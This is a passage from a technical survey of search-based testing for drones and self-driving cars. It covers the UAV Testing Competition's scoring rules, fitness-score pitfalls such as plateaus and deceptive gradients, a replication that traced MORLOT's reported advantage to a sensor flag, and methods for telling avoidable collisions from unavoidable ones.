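S is useful when the search starts with a wide gap. While the second box is too far away to affect the flight, moving it doesn't change the clearance, but S falls as the box gets closer, which gives the search a direction. If a move means the drone no longer flies through the gap, the score jumps from 6 to 19 and a greedy search rejects that move.

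On the other side of that jump, S misleads the search. Narrowing the gap from 2 metres to 1 lowers the score, although the drone flies the same route at the same clearance. A search that began with the obstacles close together would tend to push them closer still, away from the dangerous gap, unless its first 4-metre step happened to land in it. The experiment began on the favourable side, with the second obstacle far away. A tester who wants to start anywhere could use S only until the second obstacle begins to change the flight, then score by clearance.

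The company ANYbotics has also used an adapted version of Surrealist to test ANYmal, its four-legged inspection robot. On one set of generated tests, an experimental navigation algorithm completed 40.3 percent of its missions and an improved one completed 71.2 percent. If the search targeted the first algorithm's weaknesses, this comparison overstates the second algorithm's advantage.

### A contest between test generators

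Surrealist became the baseline of the UAV Testing Competition, which started in 2024 at a workshop on search-based testing. The workshop now runs it jointly with the testing conference ICST, and entrants in 2026 could choose either venue, each with its own ranking. Every tool gets the same missions and may change them only by adding boxes.

Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024) set out the first edition's rules in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024 – CPS-UAV Test Case Generation Track*. A test may have up to four boxes. They must stand on the ground inside a given rectangle, rise above the drone's flying height, not overlap, and leave a way through. Each tool could simulate 200 tests per mission and then handed in those that had failed. The judges flew up to 20 of them again, five times each, and gave every flight points for its minimum clearance:

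- 5 points below 0.25 metres, which for a drone half a metre wide, measured from its centre, is a collision
- 2 points from 0.25 to 1 metre
- 1 point from 1 to 1.5 metres
- 0 points from 1.5 metres upwards.

The score of a test is

10 × average points / (number of boxes² × average flight time in minutes).

The formula favours simple scenes, which are easier to rebuild outdoors, and short flights, which are cheaper to run. For a two-minute flight it gives these scores:

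| What the drone does | Boxes | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one box at 1.2 m | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Hits one of two boxes | 2 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Hits one of three boxes | 3 | 5 | 2.78 |
| Passes one of three boxes at 1.2 m | 3 | 1 | 0.56 |

A mild near miss with one box scores almost twice as high as a crash among three boxes. A simpler test makes a fault easier to understand, but dividing the score by the square of the number of boxes penalizes extra boxes heavily and steers tools away from faults that appear only in crowded scenes.

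Six tools competed with Surrealist in 2024. WOGAN-UAV trains a neural network to generate tests like its earlier successes, TUMB adds boxes by Monte Carlo tree search, and CAMBA mutates layouts of two boxes. DeepHyperion-UAV keeps the best test it finds for each combination of features, TAIiST uses a language model, and AmbieGen scores layouts by the length of a planned route. The last column uses counts by Shrinah and colleagues, who reanalyzed the contest's simulation data for three of the six missions.

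| Tool | Boxes | Failures handed in | Total score | Confirmed by the judges' flights, three missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN-UAV | 3 | 414 | 53.69 | 30 of 60 |
| TUMB | 1–4 | 707 | 52.00 | 25 of 60 |
| CAMBA | 2 | 234 | 41.11 | 8 of 51 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | 2 | 83 | 21.31 | 14 of 32 |
| AmbieGen | 1–4 | 358 | 18.47 | 21 of 60 |
| Surrealist | 2 | 43 | 9.67 | no data |
| TAIiST | 2–4 | 88 | 5.81 | 19 of 24 |

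TAIiST came last although its tests were the most reliable, partly because the judges gave every test beyond the first 20 half the average score of those 20, without flying it again. For one mission, TUMB submitted 151 tests. The 131 that the judges did not fly again supplied 77 percent of its points for that mission, before a deduction for tests with nearly identical flight paths.

### Thirty-three failures and no points

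On the mission CS4, CAMBA handed in 33 failures and scored zero. The contest report gives no reason, but its rules narrow the possibilities.

The deduction for similar tests could produce a score of zero, since a tool whose tests all resemble one another loses all its points. But Shrinah and colleagues count no confirmed failures among CAMBA's tests on this mission, so CAMBA apparently had no points to lose.

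Chance is another possible explanation, but an unlikely one. A drone that came within 1.4 metres of an obstacle on one flight may stay 1.6 metres away on the next and pass. But the judges would have flown 20 of the tests five times each. Even if every test had only a 5 percent chance of failing again on each flight, the chance of all 100 flights passing would be less than 1 percent.

That leaves two likelier explanations, and in either case the mistake was probably systematic. CAMBA's layouts may have broken a rule on this mission, in which case none of them earned points, because the judges flew only tests that passed a rule check. Or CAMBA's own runs may have measured failure differently from the judges' runs.

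In another such case, Surrealist submitted 79 tests for a different mission in 2026, and none of the tests that were judged was a confirmed failure. A tool's own count of failures is therefore weak evidence until someone reruns the tests.

### How the scoring changed

The organisers changed the rules in each of the next two years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations per mission | 200 | 100 | 100 |
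| Tests that count | 20 at random, half credit for the rest | 20 chosen by the tool | 20 chosen by the tool |
| Weight of failures | one combined score | 75% | 50% |
| Weight of variety | a deduction for similar flights | 25%, for the boxes | 25% for the boxes, 25% for the flight paths |

The limit of 20 meant that tools no longer gained from submitting tests in bulk and had to select their best ones. In 2025 the organisers also lowered the maximum to three boxes and began ranking the tools on each mission and adding up the ranks, so one very high score could no longer decide the contest.

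The 2025 variety score compares the ground that the boxes cover in two tests. It divides the area they share by the total area they cover together, so identical layouts get 1 and layouts with no common ground get 0. The less the tests overlap, the better the score. Shrinah and Bennett give the results:

| Tool, 2025 | Confirmed failures | Failure score | Variety score | Final value (lower is better) |
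|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Random | 24 of 57 | 17.26 | 2.57 | 6.50 |
| Evolv-1 | 20 of 60 | 13.04 | 2.57 | 7.75 |
| TGen-UQ | 2 of 17 | 1.95 | 2.84 | 10.75 |
| PALM | 40 of 60 | 4.52 | 1.47 | 12.00 |
| Surrealist | 15 of 38 | 6.21 | 0.60 | 12.00 |
| OptObstacles | 1 of 12 | 0.44 | 2.75 | 13.25 |

TGen-UQ had two confirmed failures and finished ahead of PALM, which had 40. It would have come fifth on failures alone, but its few tests hardly overlapped, and varied boxes raise the score even if the drone flies past all of them safely.

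The winner, Pseudo-Random, is the tool by Shrinah and Eder that filters layouts with a simplified simulator. It draws each test independently, without learning from earlier results, but it starts from a layout that people designed. One box lies across the drone's path and a second, 1.75 times as long, stands at right angles to it, so the drone has to fly an S-shaped curve. They placed the second box close to the first but left enough room for the planner to find a way through. Surrealist had to find such an awkward gap by moving a building, while Pseudo-Random starts with one. On a problem this small, knowing which layouts are awkward helped more than a sophisticated search did.

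The 2026 rules added a measure of variety in the flight paths. The judges measure the dynamic time warping distance between each test's path and the most similar other path in the suite, then average these distances. This corrects a weakness in judging variety by layout, because moving a box the drone never comes near changes the layout but not the flight.

The measure of box variety also changed, and is now the total ground that all the boxes cover divided by the average area of one box, with a bonus for boxes of different sizes. The ratio is 40 if no two boxes in a suite of 20 two-box tests overlap, and 1 if they all stand in the same place. Small boxes overlap less, so a tool can raise the ratio just by shrinking them.

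Shrinah and colleagues' own results suggest that this happens. After the contest, they used the 2026 rules to score their surrogate-based generator, which tends to use small boxes. It had the most varied boxes on all three missions but ranked third or fourth out of four for varied flights. They suggest that small boxes barely push the drone off course. In their recalculation, Intelligent-UAV-Gen did best of the tools that had entered the contest, followed by TLQD and Surrealist. TLQD had by far the most varied flights and fewer confirmed failures than the winner on two of the three missions.

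The division by flight time and by the square of the number of boxes survived all these changes.

### Obstacles that move

The contest's boxes are stationary. *StellaUAV* (Schmidt and Pretschner, 2022) also searches over the starting positions and velocities of moving obstacles, as well as wind and fog. The score is again the minimum clearance minus a required distance.

Moving obstacles make it easy to generate unfair tests, because no drone can dodge an obstacle that moves fast enough. StellaUAV therefore limits the obstacles' speed and keeps them away from the take-off and landing areas. Tests can still be unfair under this speed limit, because a drone with only a forward-facing camera, like the one in the PX4 studies, cannot see even a slow obstacle approaching from behind.

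Schmidt and Pretschner found several violations with moving obstacles, but their drone handled scenes with only stationary obstacles rather well. The contest tools produced hundreds of failures with stationary boxes, but they place tall walls to force the drone through awkward gaps. A few separate obstacles in open country are much easier to fly around.

The choice of search algorithm also affected the results, by as much as 20 percent. In one situation where NSGA-II had found no violation, a combination of algorithms found one.

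### When the drone keeps changing its mind

In Surrealist's crash scenes, the drone hesitated in front of the gap before it flew in. Minimum clearance doesn't measure this hesitation, so Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues looked for it in the waypoints that PX4-Avoidance sends to the autopilot. If the module sends the drone left, then right, then left again, they call its decisions uncertain.

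Researchers generated about 5,000 simulated flights with obstacles meant to be difficult and labelled some of them by hand. Uncertain decisions came before 64 percent of unsafe states in one dataset and 89 percent in the other. Of the uncertain decisions, 50 and 74 percent led to an unsafe state. So the drone often hesitates and then gets through safely, and in 11 to 36 percent of unsafe cases it flies too close without clear hesitation.

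The study's definition of uncertainty lists crashing into nearby obstacles as a possible symptom, so the definition itself may account for part of the link between uncertainty and danger. The flights were also chosen to be difficult, so the percentages could be quite different on ordinary missions.

Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues then built a monitor, Superialist, that learns what normal waypoints look like and raises an alarm when new ones don't fit. Up to 96 percent of its alarms correctly identified uncertain behaviour, but at most 74 percent correctly predicted unsafe flight.

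The same signal could help a search. A scene in which the drone's waypoints are inconsistent may be one small change away from a crash, even if the drone keeps a safe distance from obstacles. A second score for inconsistent waypoints would identify such scenes while the clearance is still large. The search would still need the clearance score, because inconsistency alone would miss drones that fly steadily into an obstacle.

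On average, the drone made its first uncertain decision 3.6 metres from an obstacle, about 46 seconds before it came within 1 metre. A drone that takes that long to cover such a short distance is mostly hovering and turning, and the contest's formula gives longer flights lower scores. If the hesitation adds 46 seconds to a two-minute flight, a crash with two boxes scores 4.5 instead of 6.25.

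## Scores that give the search no direction or the wrong one

Surrealist's summed distance keeps improving as two boxes move together, even after the gap is too narrow for the drone to enter. Scores for cars can also mislead a search, even if the units are balanced and every scenario runs in the full simulator. The score may stay the same across many scenarios, improve in the wrong direction, contain parts that cancel out, or reach zero at a different point from where the oracle's verdict changes.

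### Plateaus

Some requirements, such as stopping at a red light, have only two outcomes. Suppose the light turns red 10 seconds into a run, and the search can change how far from the light the car starts.

| Car crosses the stop line at | Rule | Score: 1 if kept, 0 if broken | Score: seconds left before red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | kept | 1 | 6.0 |
| 9.7 s | kept | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10.2 s | broken | 0 | −0.2 |

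The first two runs get the same yes-or-no score, although the second is only 0.3 seconds away from a violation. A region of scenarios with equal scores is called a plateau. A search on a plateau gets no feedback, so its changes are random. It can even do worse than random testing, which draws each scenario independently and so covers the domain faster than a search that stays close to the last scenario.

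The last column gives the search a direction, but only for cars that cross the line. If a car stops at the light, the tester needs another measure, such as how far short of the line it stopped.

### Deception

A score can also vary smoothly and lead the search away from the failure. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the road, and the search varies how far from the car's path the pedestrian starts. A parked van hides anyone who starts, say, 6 metres away.

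| Pedestrian starts at | What the car does | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | notices the pedestrian too late | 0 m (collision) |
| 5 m | brakes early | 3.0 m |
| 4 m | brakes a little later | 2.5 m |
| 3 m | brakes later still | 2.0 m |
| 2 m | brakes hard | 1.2 m |
| 1 m | treats the road as blocked and stops well short | 6.0 m |

A greedy search that starts at 4 metres and moves one metre at a time goes to 3, then 2, and stops. Each step brings the pedestrian closer to the car but moves the search further from the value that would cause a collision.

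Whether a score is deceptive depends on the driving software as well as the formula. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) parked two cars on the shoulders of a road in CARLA and narrowed the corridor between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. The test car was 1.84 metres wide, and they classed corridors under 2.30 metres as blocked. Each of seven driving systems made 12 runs at blocked widths. Three systems stopped every time, and two hit the parked cars every time. Narrowing the corridor therefore leads a search to collisions with some systems. With others, clearance shrinks until the car stops before entering, then jumps to the car's distance from the parked cars.

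Deception can be worse when the search follows the slope of a distance formula. This is possible with a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in another vehicle's steering or acceleration would change the score. Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *ReGentS*, analyse an earlier method of this kind, KING, which minimises

min over vehicles i of (1/T) Σ d(ego, i, t),

the average distance between the ego vehicle and whichever other vehicle is closest on average. They found that the minimum can tie the search to the vehicle it picks first. In one scene, it kept working on a stationary car when another car, turning at the junction, could have produced a more useful collision. The average causes trouble too, because it favours a car that trails the ego vehicle at 8 metres over one that cuts across a metre in front and drives away.

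The steering problem is less obvious. Suppose both cars travel at 10 metres per second, with the other car 20 metres ahead.

| What the car in front does for one second | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|
| drives straight on | 20.0 m |
| heads 30 degrees off to one side | 19.3 m |
| brakes to an average of 5 m/s | 15.0 m |

When the car in front turns away, its distance to the ego vehicle shrinks slightly because it makes less progress along the road. If that car already points a little to one side, a search that follows the slope of the distance score turns it further, out of the ego vehicle's path. Yin and colleagues show a scene in which slowing down would have been enough to cause a collision, but the car swerved and hit a different vehicle.

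### Parts that pull against each other

Kim and colleagues score Apollo with a weighted sum of how close the car comes to other vehicles, its average distance from the lane centre, and the angle between its heading and the lane. They concede that danger may not rise in proportion as distance shrinks. Good driving can also improve one part of the score while worsening another.

Suppose a car passes a parked van with 0.5 metres to spare if it stays in the middle of its lane. A simplified score subtracts the car's offset from its clearance, so a lower number means more danger. If the car moves over by s metres, it gets

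(0.5 + s) − s = 0.5.

The total score is the same whether the driver squeezes past, moves over sensibly or swerves 3 metres into oncoming traffic. Its parts vary, but the changes cancel out, so the total gives the search no direction.

The score in Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues' PAFOT rewards both small distances and short runs, which may conflict. A near miss that makes the car brake hard can lengthen the run, which cancels some of the reward.

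Multiplying the parts doesn't remove the conflict. CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that collisions and broken rules reduce, and higher is better. A car that correctly stops at a blocked corridor can score lower than one that forces its way through and takes the penalty, because the stopped car leaves most of its route unfinished. Bulat and colleagues compared two driving systems in the same traffic with the corridor completely closed. TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive pushed past the parked cars and scored 54.5.

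| System | Average score, passable widths | Average score, blocked widths | Behaviour in 12 blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 52.2 | hit the cars every time |
| TF++ | 78.1 | 40.6 | stopped every time |
| TFv6 | 76.9 | 39.1 | stopped every time |
| Rule-based expert | 69.9 | 37.8 | stopped every time |
| BridgeDrive | 76.0 | 36.1 | hit the cars every time |

BridgeDrive's low average shows that making contact doesn't always lead to a higher driving score. But a tester who minimises that score to find failures could easily keep runs in which the car stops correctly and discard runs in which it collides.

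Bulat and colleagues separate two things that the driving score mixes, whether the car attempted the passage and whether it got through without contact. Their summary measure, decision accuracy, averages the share of passable runs that the car completes cleanly and the share of blocked runs in which it stops. A car that always stops gets 0.5, and one that always drives on gets at most 0.5. Decision accuracy is better than the driving score for comparing finished systems, but it counts each run only as right or wrong, so a search guided by it alone would be back on a plateau.

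### A zero in the wrong place

*Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) describes a search for roads on which a car leaves its lane. The score is half the lane width minus the distance from the lane centre to the car. The oracle reports a failure when more than a set percentage of the car's area is outside the lane.

In a 3.5-metre lane, the score reaches zero when the middle of the car is on the line, with half of the car outside. If the oracle allows 30 percent of the car to be outside, a car 1.9 metres wide has already failed at a score of 0.38. If it allows 85 percent, the car doesn't fail until the score reaches −0.67. This difference may not matter to a search that only ranks scenarios, but a search that stops at zero, or drops a requirement from its list there, will do so too late in the first case and too early in the second.

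Moving the score's zero point isn't always enough, because the score and the oracle may rank runs differently. In this example, the car is 4.5 metres long and the oracle's tolerance is 30 percent.

| Run | Distance from lane centre | Score | Area outside | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parallel to the lane | 1.3 m | 0.45 | 26% | pass |
| Car skids until it is sideways | 1.0 m | 0.75 | 33% | fail |

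The run with the safer score is the one that fails.

Two reasonable lane checks can also disagree. One check in *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) fails a car that stays more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its route for 2 seconds, not counting junctions. A separate check tests whether the car's whole outline is on the drivable area. In the 3.5-metre lane, a car that drives steadily 0.6 metres off-centre fails the first check, although its side is still 20 centimetres inside the lane. If the car instead veers one metre off-centre for one second, it passes that check even though its side crosses the line.

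Sorokin and colleagues' lane-keeping example avoids the mismatch, because its score and verdict use the same distance.

### How a flag decided a comparison

An incorrect score of zero also determined the result of a well-known study. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2023) presented MORLOT, a reinforcement-learning tester that outperformed random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the original code.

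MORLOT tests TransFuser, a neural-network driver, in the CARLA simulator on a straight route, a left turn and a right turn. It controls a vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather, choosing one of 17 small actions at each step, such as slightly more throttle. It searches for violations of six requirements: stay in the lane, avoid hitting the vehicle, avoid hitting the pedestrian, avoid hitting fixed objects, reach the destination in time, and obey red lights.

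For most requirements, MORLOT's reward is 1 divided by the distance d to a violation, and 1,000,000 once the violation occurs, so a higher reward is worse for the car. The reward changes little far from a collision and sharply close to one. With d in metres, moving from 20 metres to 10 raises it by only 0.05, while moving from 1 metre to 0.5 raises it by 1. MORLOT keeps a separate table of learned values for each requirement and tries to violate the unbroken requirement with the highest current reward. If the vehicle is 10 metres away and the pedestrian 20, it tries to cause a collision with the vehicle.

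The original code has a true-or-false setting, "RL", that controls how the program detects violations. The instructions didn't mention it at first. With the default, "true", MORLOT reads CARLA's collision and lane sensors at every step, while random testing doesn't use the sensors and counts a collision only if the calculated distance falls to zero.

That distance is measured between the centres of the two objects' collision boxes, but the sensors respond when the boxes touch. In most of the collisions that the sensors detected, the distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the random tests caused collisions that were not counted. MORLOT was unaffected because its code sets the distance to the violation threshold whenever a sensor detects a collision.

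Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and both versions of random testing 20 times on each route, for four hours each time. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With distances alone, random testing recorded no collisions with the vehicle in front in any of its 60 runs, but with the sensors on, it averaged 9.2 per run in the left turn. MORLOT and the distance-only version matched the original paper's results, which is strong evidence that MORLOT's reported advantage came from the measurement. With the sensors on for both, the methods showed no statistically significant difference in how many requirements they broke or how quickly they broke them.

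### Why MORLOT learned so little

The learning method is part of the explanation. MORLOT describes each situation by 19 numbers, including exact positions and speeds, and treats any new combination as a new situation. Its tables grew at a nearly constant rate throughout the run, so it hardly ever returned to a situation it had learned about.

The rewards also have several of the defects above. The red-light reward is zero until the car runs a light, which is a plateau. The reward for missing the destination starts high and falls as the car advances, almost regardless of what MORLOT does. The reward for hitting fixed objects has the third-highest average, probably because some of them are always near the road, but no method ever made the car hit one. After breaking the easy requirements, MORLOT spent the rest of its time trying to cause this collision.

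### One requirement and a deep learner

In an extension of the study, Giamattei and colleagues gave the program one requirement at a time, so that rewards for different requirements could no longer compete. They kept the reward formula but replaced the table with a neural network (a method called DQN), which can treat similar situations alike. They also ended a run when a violation occurred or, in the tests with the vehicle in front, when the car had overtaken that vehicle.

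The first tests covered collisions with the vehicle in front. Even with this single requirement, the table-based learner still did no better than random testing on any route. DQN had mixed results against random testing.

| Requirement | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit the vehicle in front | DQN better | random better | DQN better |
| Don't hit the pedestrian | random better | no significant difference | random better |
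| Keep the lane | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

On the two routes where DQN did better, it caused about twice as many collisions with the vehicle as random testing. On the straight route, it caused its first collision an hour earlier on average.

In the left turn, DQN reduced the average distance between the vehicles but caused fewer collisions. Most crashes on this route happened after the vehicle in front hit an obstacle and stopped with its tail in the car's lane. The obstacle was straight ahead, and random actions tended to keep the vehicle going straight because only 4 of the 17 actions affected it and those often cancelled out. DQN learned to steer the vehicle towards the car for an immediate reward, so the vehicle usually missed the obstacle. On the other two routes, steering closer to the car also sent the vehicle into obstacles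 beside the road, so the same reward led to collisions.

Giamattei and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning (DQN) is promising where random testing finds few failures. The results for the vehicle and the pedestrian fit that pattern, but only two of the nine comparisons significantly favour DQN, and three favour random testing. They suggest rewarding the probability of a collision instead of closeness, describing positions relative to the car, and holding each action for several steps so that its effect becomes visible.

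### Is leaving the lane centre a sign of failure?

Blattner and colleagues argue that a car's distance from the lane centre is a poor guide in lane-keeping tests, because good drivers move to the outside of a lane before a bend and then cut towards the inside. This widens the curve they follow and reduces the sideways force.

On a right-angled bend with a radius of 20 metres, a car that can move 0.8 metres either way without touching a line can use the whole lane to follow a curve with a radius of about 24.7 metres. This lowers its sideways acceleration by 19 percent at the same speed. But a score that measures the gap between the car's side and the line falls to zero, as if the car were about to fail, even though it is taking the bend more gently.

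The argument is weaker for a lane-keeping assistant that should stay in the middle of the lane, because a large offset is then a fault or close to one. Sorokin and colleagues chose the same measure because several earlier studies had found it effective at exposing failures.

Results from a broader driving task support the objection. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, compares failing runs with clean ones. The car was more than half a metre from its planned route in 27 of 38 failing runs and 50 of 70 clean ones, which is 71 percent of each. It was more than 3 metres away in 21 percent of failing runs and 10 percent of clean ones, so only large distances separated the groups at all, and most failing runs never reached them. The team decided not to use route distance as a warning signal. But they were trying to predict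 failures during a drive, and route distance might still help a search rank finished runs.

As an alternative, Blattner and colleagues trained a Transformer on 12,561 stretches of road, each 50 metres long, from earlier simulations. Their tool, Frenilla, predicts the probability that the car will be out of its lane at each point on a new road. A road's score is the sum of these probabilities, and a genetic algorithm looks for high-scoring roads that differ from one another.

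BeamNG's built-in driver failed on 64 percent of the roads Frenilla generated. That comes to about 509 failures in two hours of simulation, compared with 20 to 25 for the earlier generator Frenetic in a 2021 contest. But Blattner and colleagues took Frenetic's figure from the contest report instead of rerunning the generator, and they used a newer version of the simulator. They also generated Frenilla's roads beforehand and counted only simulation time.

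The generated roads may not be very new, either. Their average distance to the nearest training example was below the limit Frenilla uses to reject duplicates, though about 300 of the 1,174 roads were above it. The predictor also detected only 52 percent of the points where the car left its lane, though it correctly identified 96 percent of the points where the car stayed in its lane.

Summing probabilities can favor many low ones over a few high ones. A road with 50 points at 10 percent each scores 5, while a road with four points at 95 percent each scores 3.8, even though the second is a more convincing test. Most importantly, the experiment didn't run the same genetic algorithm with lane distance as its score, so it shows that a learned score can find many failures but not that lane distance would have found fewer.

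### Measuring how flat a score is

Researchers who test ordinary software have studied plateaus more systematically by analysing the fitness landscape, which consists of the possible tests, their scores and a rule for which tests are neighbours. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) analyses the landscapes of 23 web services. The search tries to make a program take a particular branch, and the score measures how close the program came.

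They start from a random test, make 1,000 random changes in a row and record the score after each. They then calculate six measures from this random walk. The example column shows each measure for an invented walk with ten scores: 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4.

| Measure | What it is | Example | Average, 23 services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | correlation between each score and the next | 0.49 | 0.865 |
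| Neutrality distance | longest stretch of equal scores, as a share of the walk | 0.40 | 0.820 |
| Neutrality volume | number of level stretches divided by the length of the walk | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Information content | −Σ P log₆ P over neighbouring pairs of unlike changes | 0.58 | 0.051 |
| Partial information content | share of changes left after removing zeros and repeats | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Density-basin information | −Σ P log₃ P over neighbouring pairs of like changes | 0.32 | 0.022 |

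For the last three, the program first reduces every change to "up", "down" or "none", and P is the share of pairs of each kind.

On average, the longest level stretch took up 82 percent of a walk, so these landscapes are mostly flat. For the 4,437 of 7,029 branches that were hard for both guided and random search, the average was 98 percent. Sahin and colleagues trace most plateaus to yes-or-no variables and checks for missing values. A red-light rule is also a yes-or-no condition.

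Success rates tended to be lower on flatter landscapes, with a correlation of −0.58 between success rate and neutrality distance. They tended to be higher where the score rose and fell more often during a walk, although a rugged landscape can trap a search. The link between flatness and low success follows partly from the definitions, because the score must change when a walk happens to take a branch, which makes easy branches look less flat.

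A tester could take a similar walk through driving scenarios. A hundred steps at two minutes each would take a little over three hours, much less time than a long search on a plateau.

### Folding a plateau

Han, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, reshape the search space so that one step can cross a plateau. This work also concerns ordinary programs, specifically Python programs with whole-number inputs. When a greedy search gets stuck, SHIFT varies one input at a time in both directions to find where the flat stretch begins and ends. If it starts at s and has length L, the program gives each point x inside it a new coordinate

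z = s + 1 / (1 + e^(−5((x − s)/L − 1/2))).

A plateau from 100 to 1,100 shrinks to less than one unit wide, and its midpoint moves from 600 to 100.5. A step of one unit now leaves the plateau. The inputs stay in the same order and each still has its own coordinate, so the best input stays the best.

On 38 programs, many chosen or written to be difficult, SHIFT reached 95.8 percent of the targets with 20 seconds for each. Plain greedy search reached 94.4 percent and a genetic algorithm 92.6 percent. The overall gain is small because most targets were easy. On one program with long plateaus, SHIFT reached 100 percent, greedy search 83 percent and the genetic algorithm 57 percent.

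SHIFT is hard to transfer to driving because it may try up to 1,000 values of one input to find the edge of a plateau. That takes moments with a small Python function but 33 hours with two-minute simulations. Writing a graded score for a red-light rule takes much less time.

### Checks before a long search

The simplest way to check a score is to run a few hundred random scenarios, apply the oracle, and compare the scores of failures and passes, as the GatedVLA team did with route distance. But a score that uses the oracle's own formula will pass this check automatically, even if it doesn't guide the search from safe runs toward failures.

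A stronger version uses only runs that passed. The tester takes the 20 with the most dangerous scores and the 20 with the safest, runs ten slightly changed versions of each, and counts the failures. If the first group produces 30 failures and the second produces 8, the score is guiding the search towards failures. Similar counts suggest a plateau, and a higher count in the second group suggests deception. The 400 simulations take about 13 hours at two minutes each.

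Guided and random tests also need the same oracle, and the safest way to ensure this is to save every recording and run the same program on all of them afterwards. The tester can first stage a few obvious collisions from different angles and confirm that the program reports each one. In the MORLOT experiment, one staged crash under the random tester's settings could have exposed the problem.

If the score has several parts, the tester can remove one at a time and repeat the search, much as Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did with their staged score. A score with three parts needs four versions, each run perhaps ten times because searches vary by chance. The tester has to compare the versions by the number of failures the oracle confirms, because removing a part changes the scale of the score. If that number stays the same or rises when a part is removed, the part isn't helping.

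## Collisions that say little about the vehicle's software

Even when the score leads the search to collisions and the oracle confirms every one, the collisions may not reveal anything wrong with the software, because some crashes would have happened to any driver.

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s². Its braking distance is

v² / (2a) = 14² / (2 × 8) = 12.3 metres.

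The search varies how far ahead of the car a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. If the software takes half a second to react, the car travels 7 metres before it starts braking, so it needs 19.3 metres in all to stop.

| Pedestrian steps out at | Clearance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 20.8 m | none |
| 25 m | 5.8 m | none |
| 20 m | 0.8 m | none |
| 15 m | 0 m | 8.2 m/s |
| 10 m | 0 m | 12.2 m/s |

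The brake works properly in every row, and clearance shrinks only because the pedestrian leaves the car less room. A score that also counts impact speed, like the one in *OpenSBT*, leads the search to the bottom row, where even software that reacted instantly would hit the pedestrian at 6 metres per second.

According to *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), earlier searches mainly aimed for near-collisions, so many tools share this bias. The bias grows as the driving software improves, because engineers fix the avoidable crashes and the unavoidable ones make up a larger share of what the search finds.

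Even unguided testing can collect useless crashes. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues ran a random generator against Apollo for 240 hours and got 1,109 collision scenarios. They checked each one by hand and found the other vehicle at fault every time, including 1,097 scenarios in which it rear-ended Apollo's car. The generator's vehicles kept a constant speed and ignored everyone else. Huai and colleagues consider this similar to what AV-Fuzzer, AutoFuzz and scenoRITA do, but they did not run those tools, so the result doesn't show how many of those tools' collisions were useless.

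A collision is avoidable if a competent controller in the same position could have prevented it. Methods for identifying avoidable collisions differ in their definition of competence and in how early the controller may start to act.

### Replaying the last two seconds

One method is to rewind the simulation and let the car try again. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) did this at simulated junctions. The ego vehicle had a simple planner that slows for vehicles in its path, and trained driving policies controlled two other cars. In each set of tests, 50 policies drove from 300 starting layouts.

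After a collision, the program goes back two seconds and tries up to 100 other settings of the planner's three parameters. If none prevents the crash, a different controller takes over. It has learned to estimate how likely an action is to end in a crash, and at every step it picks the action with the lowest estimate from 30 random ones. The other cars react to the ego vehicle's new actions.

| Junction test, 15,000 runs each | Collisions | Other settings escaped | Only the other controller escaped | No escape found |
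|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns, similar policies | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns, varied policies | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses, similar policies | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses, varied policies | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Across the four tests, the program found no way to avoid 134 of the 511 collisions, about a quarter. In some of these, another car had left its course and headed straight for the ego vehicle.

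A successful replay can also suggest a repair. In one crash, the car in front stopped suddenly in a bend. The ego vehicle braked, then accelerated and hit it, because the planner checked too narrow an angle. A wider angle should have prevented the crash, although it might make the planner react to irrelevant cars.

The labels can be wrong in both directions. A crash can be labelled avoidable because one of 100 attempts escaped by luck, or unavoidable because the replacement controller was poor. The two-second limit can also produce wrong labels at higher speeds. The cars in this study drove at no more than 2 metres per second and could stop within two seconds. On a wet motorway, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, but two seconds before it hits a stationary queue it is only 60 metres away. A replay would label that crash unavoidable even if the software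 had ignored the queue for ten seconds.

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) also change the planner's settings, but they rerun the whole scenario. The industrial planner they test lists possible paths, gives each a weighted penalty and follows the path with the lowest penalty. They call a collision avoidable if different weights would have prevented it.

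They compared two searches. The first looks for a collision and then for weights that prevent it. The second looks for both at once, and it found more avoidable collisions, sometimes where the first found none. This may be because the first search settles on crashes so severe that no weights can prevent them, as one would expect from the pedestrian example.

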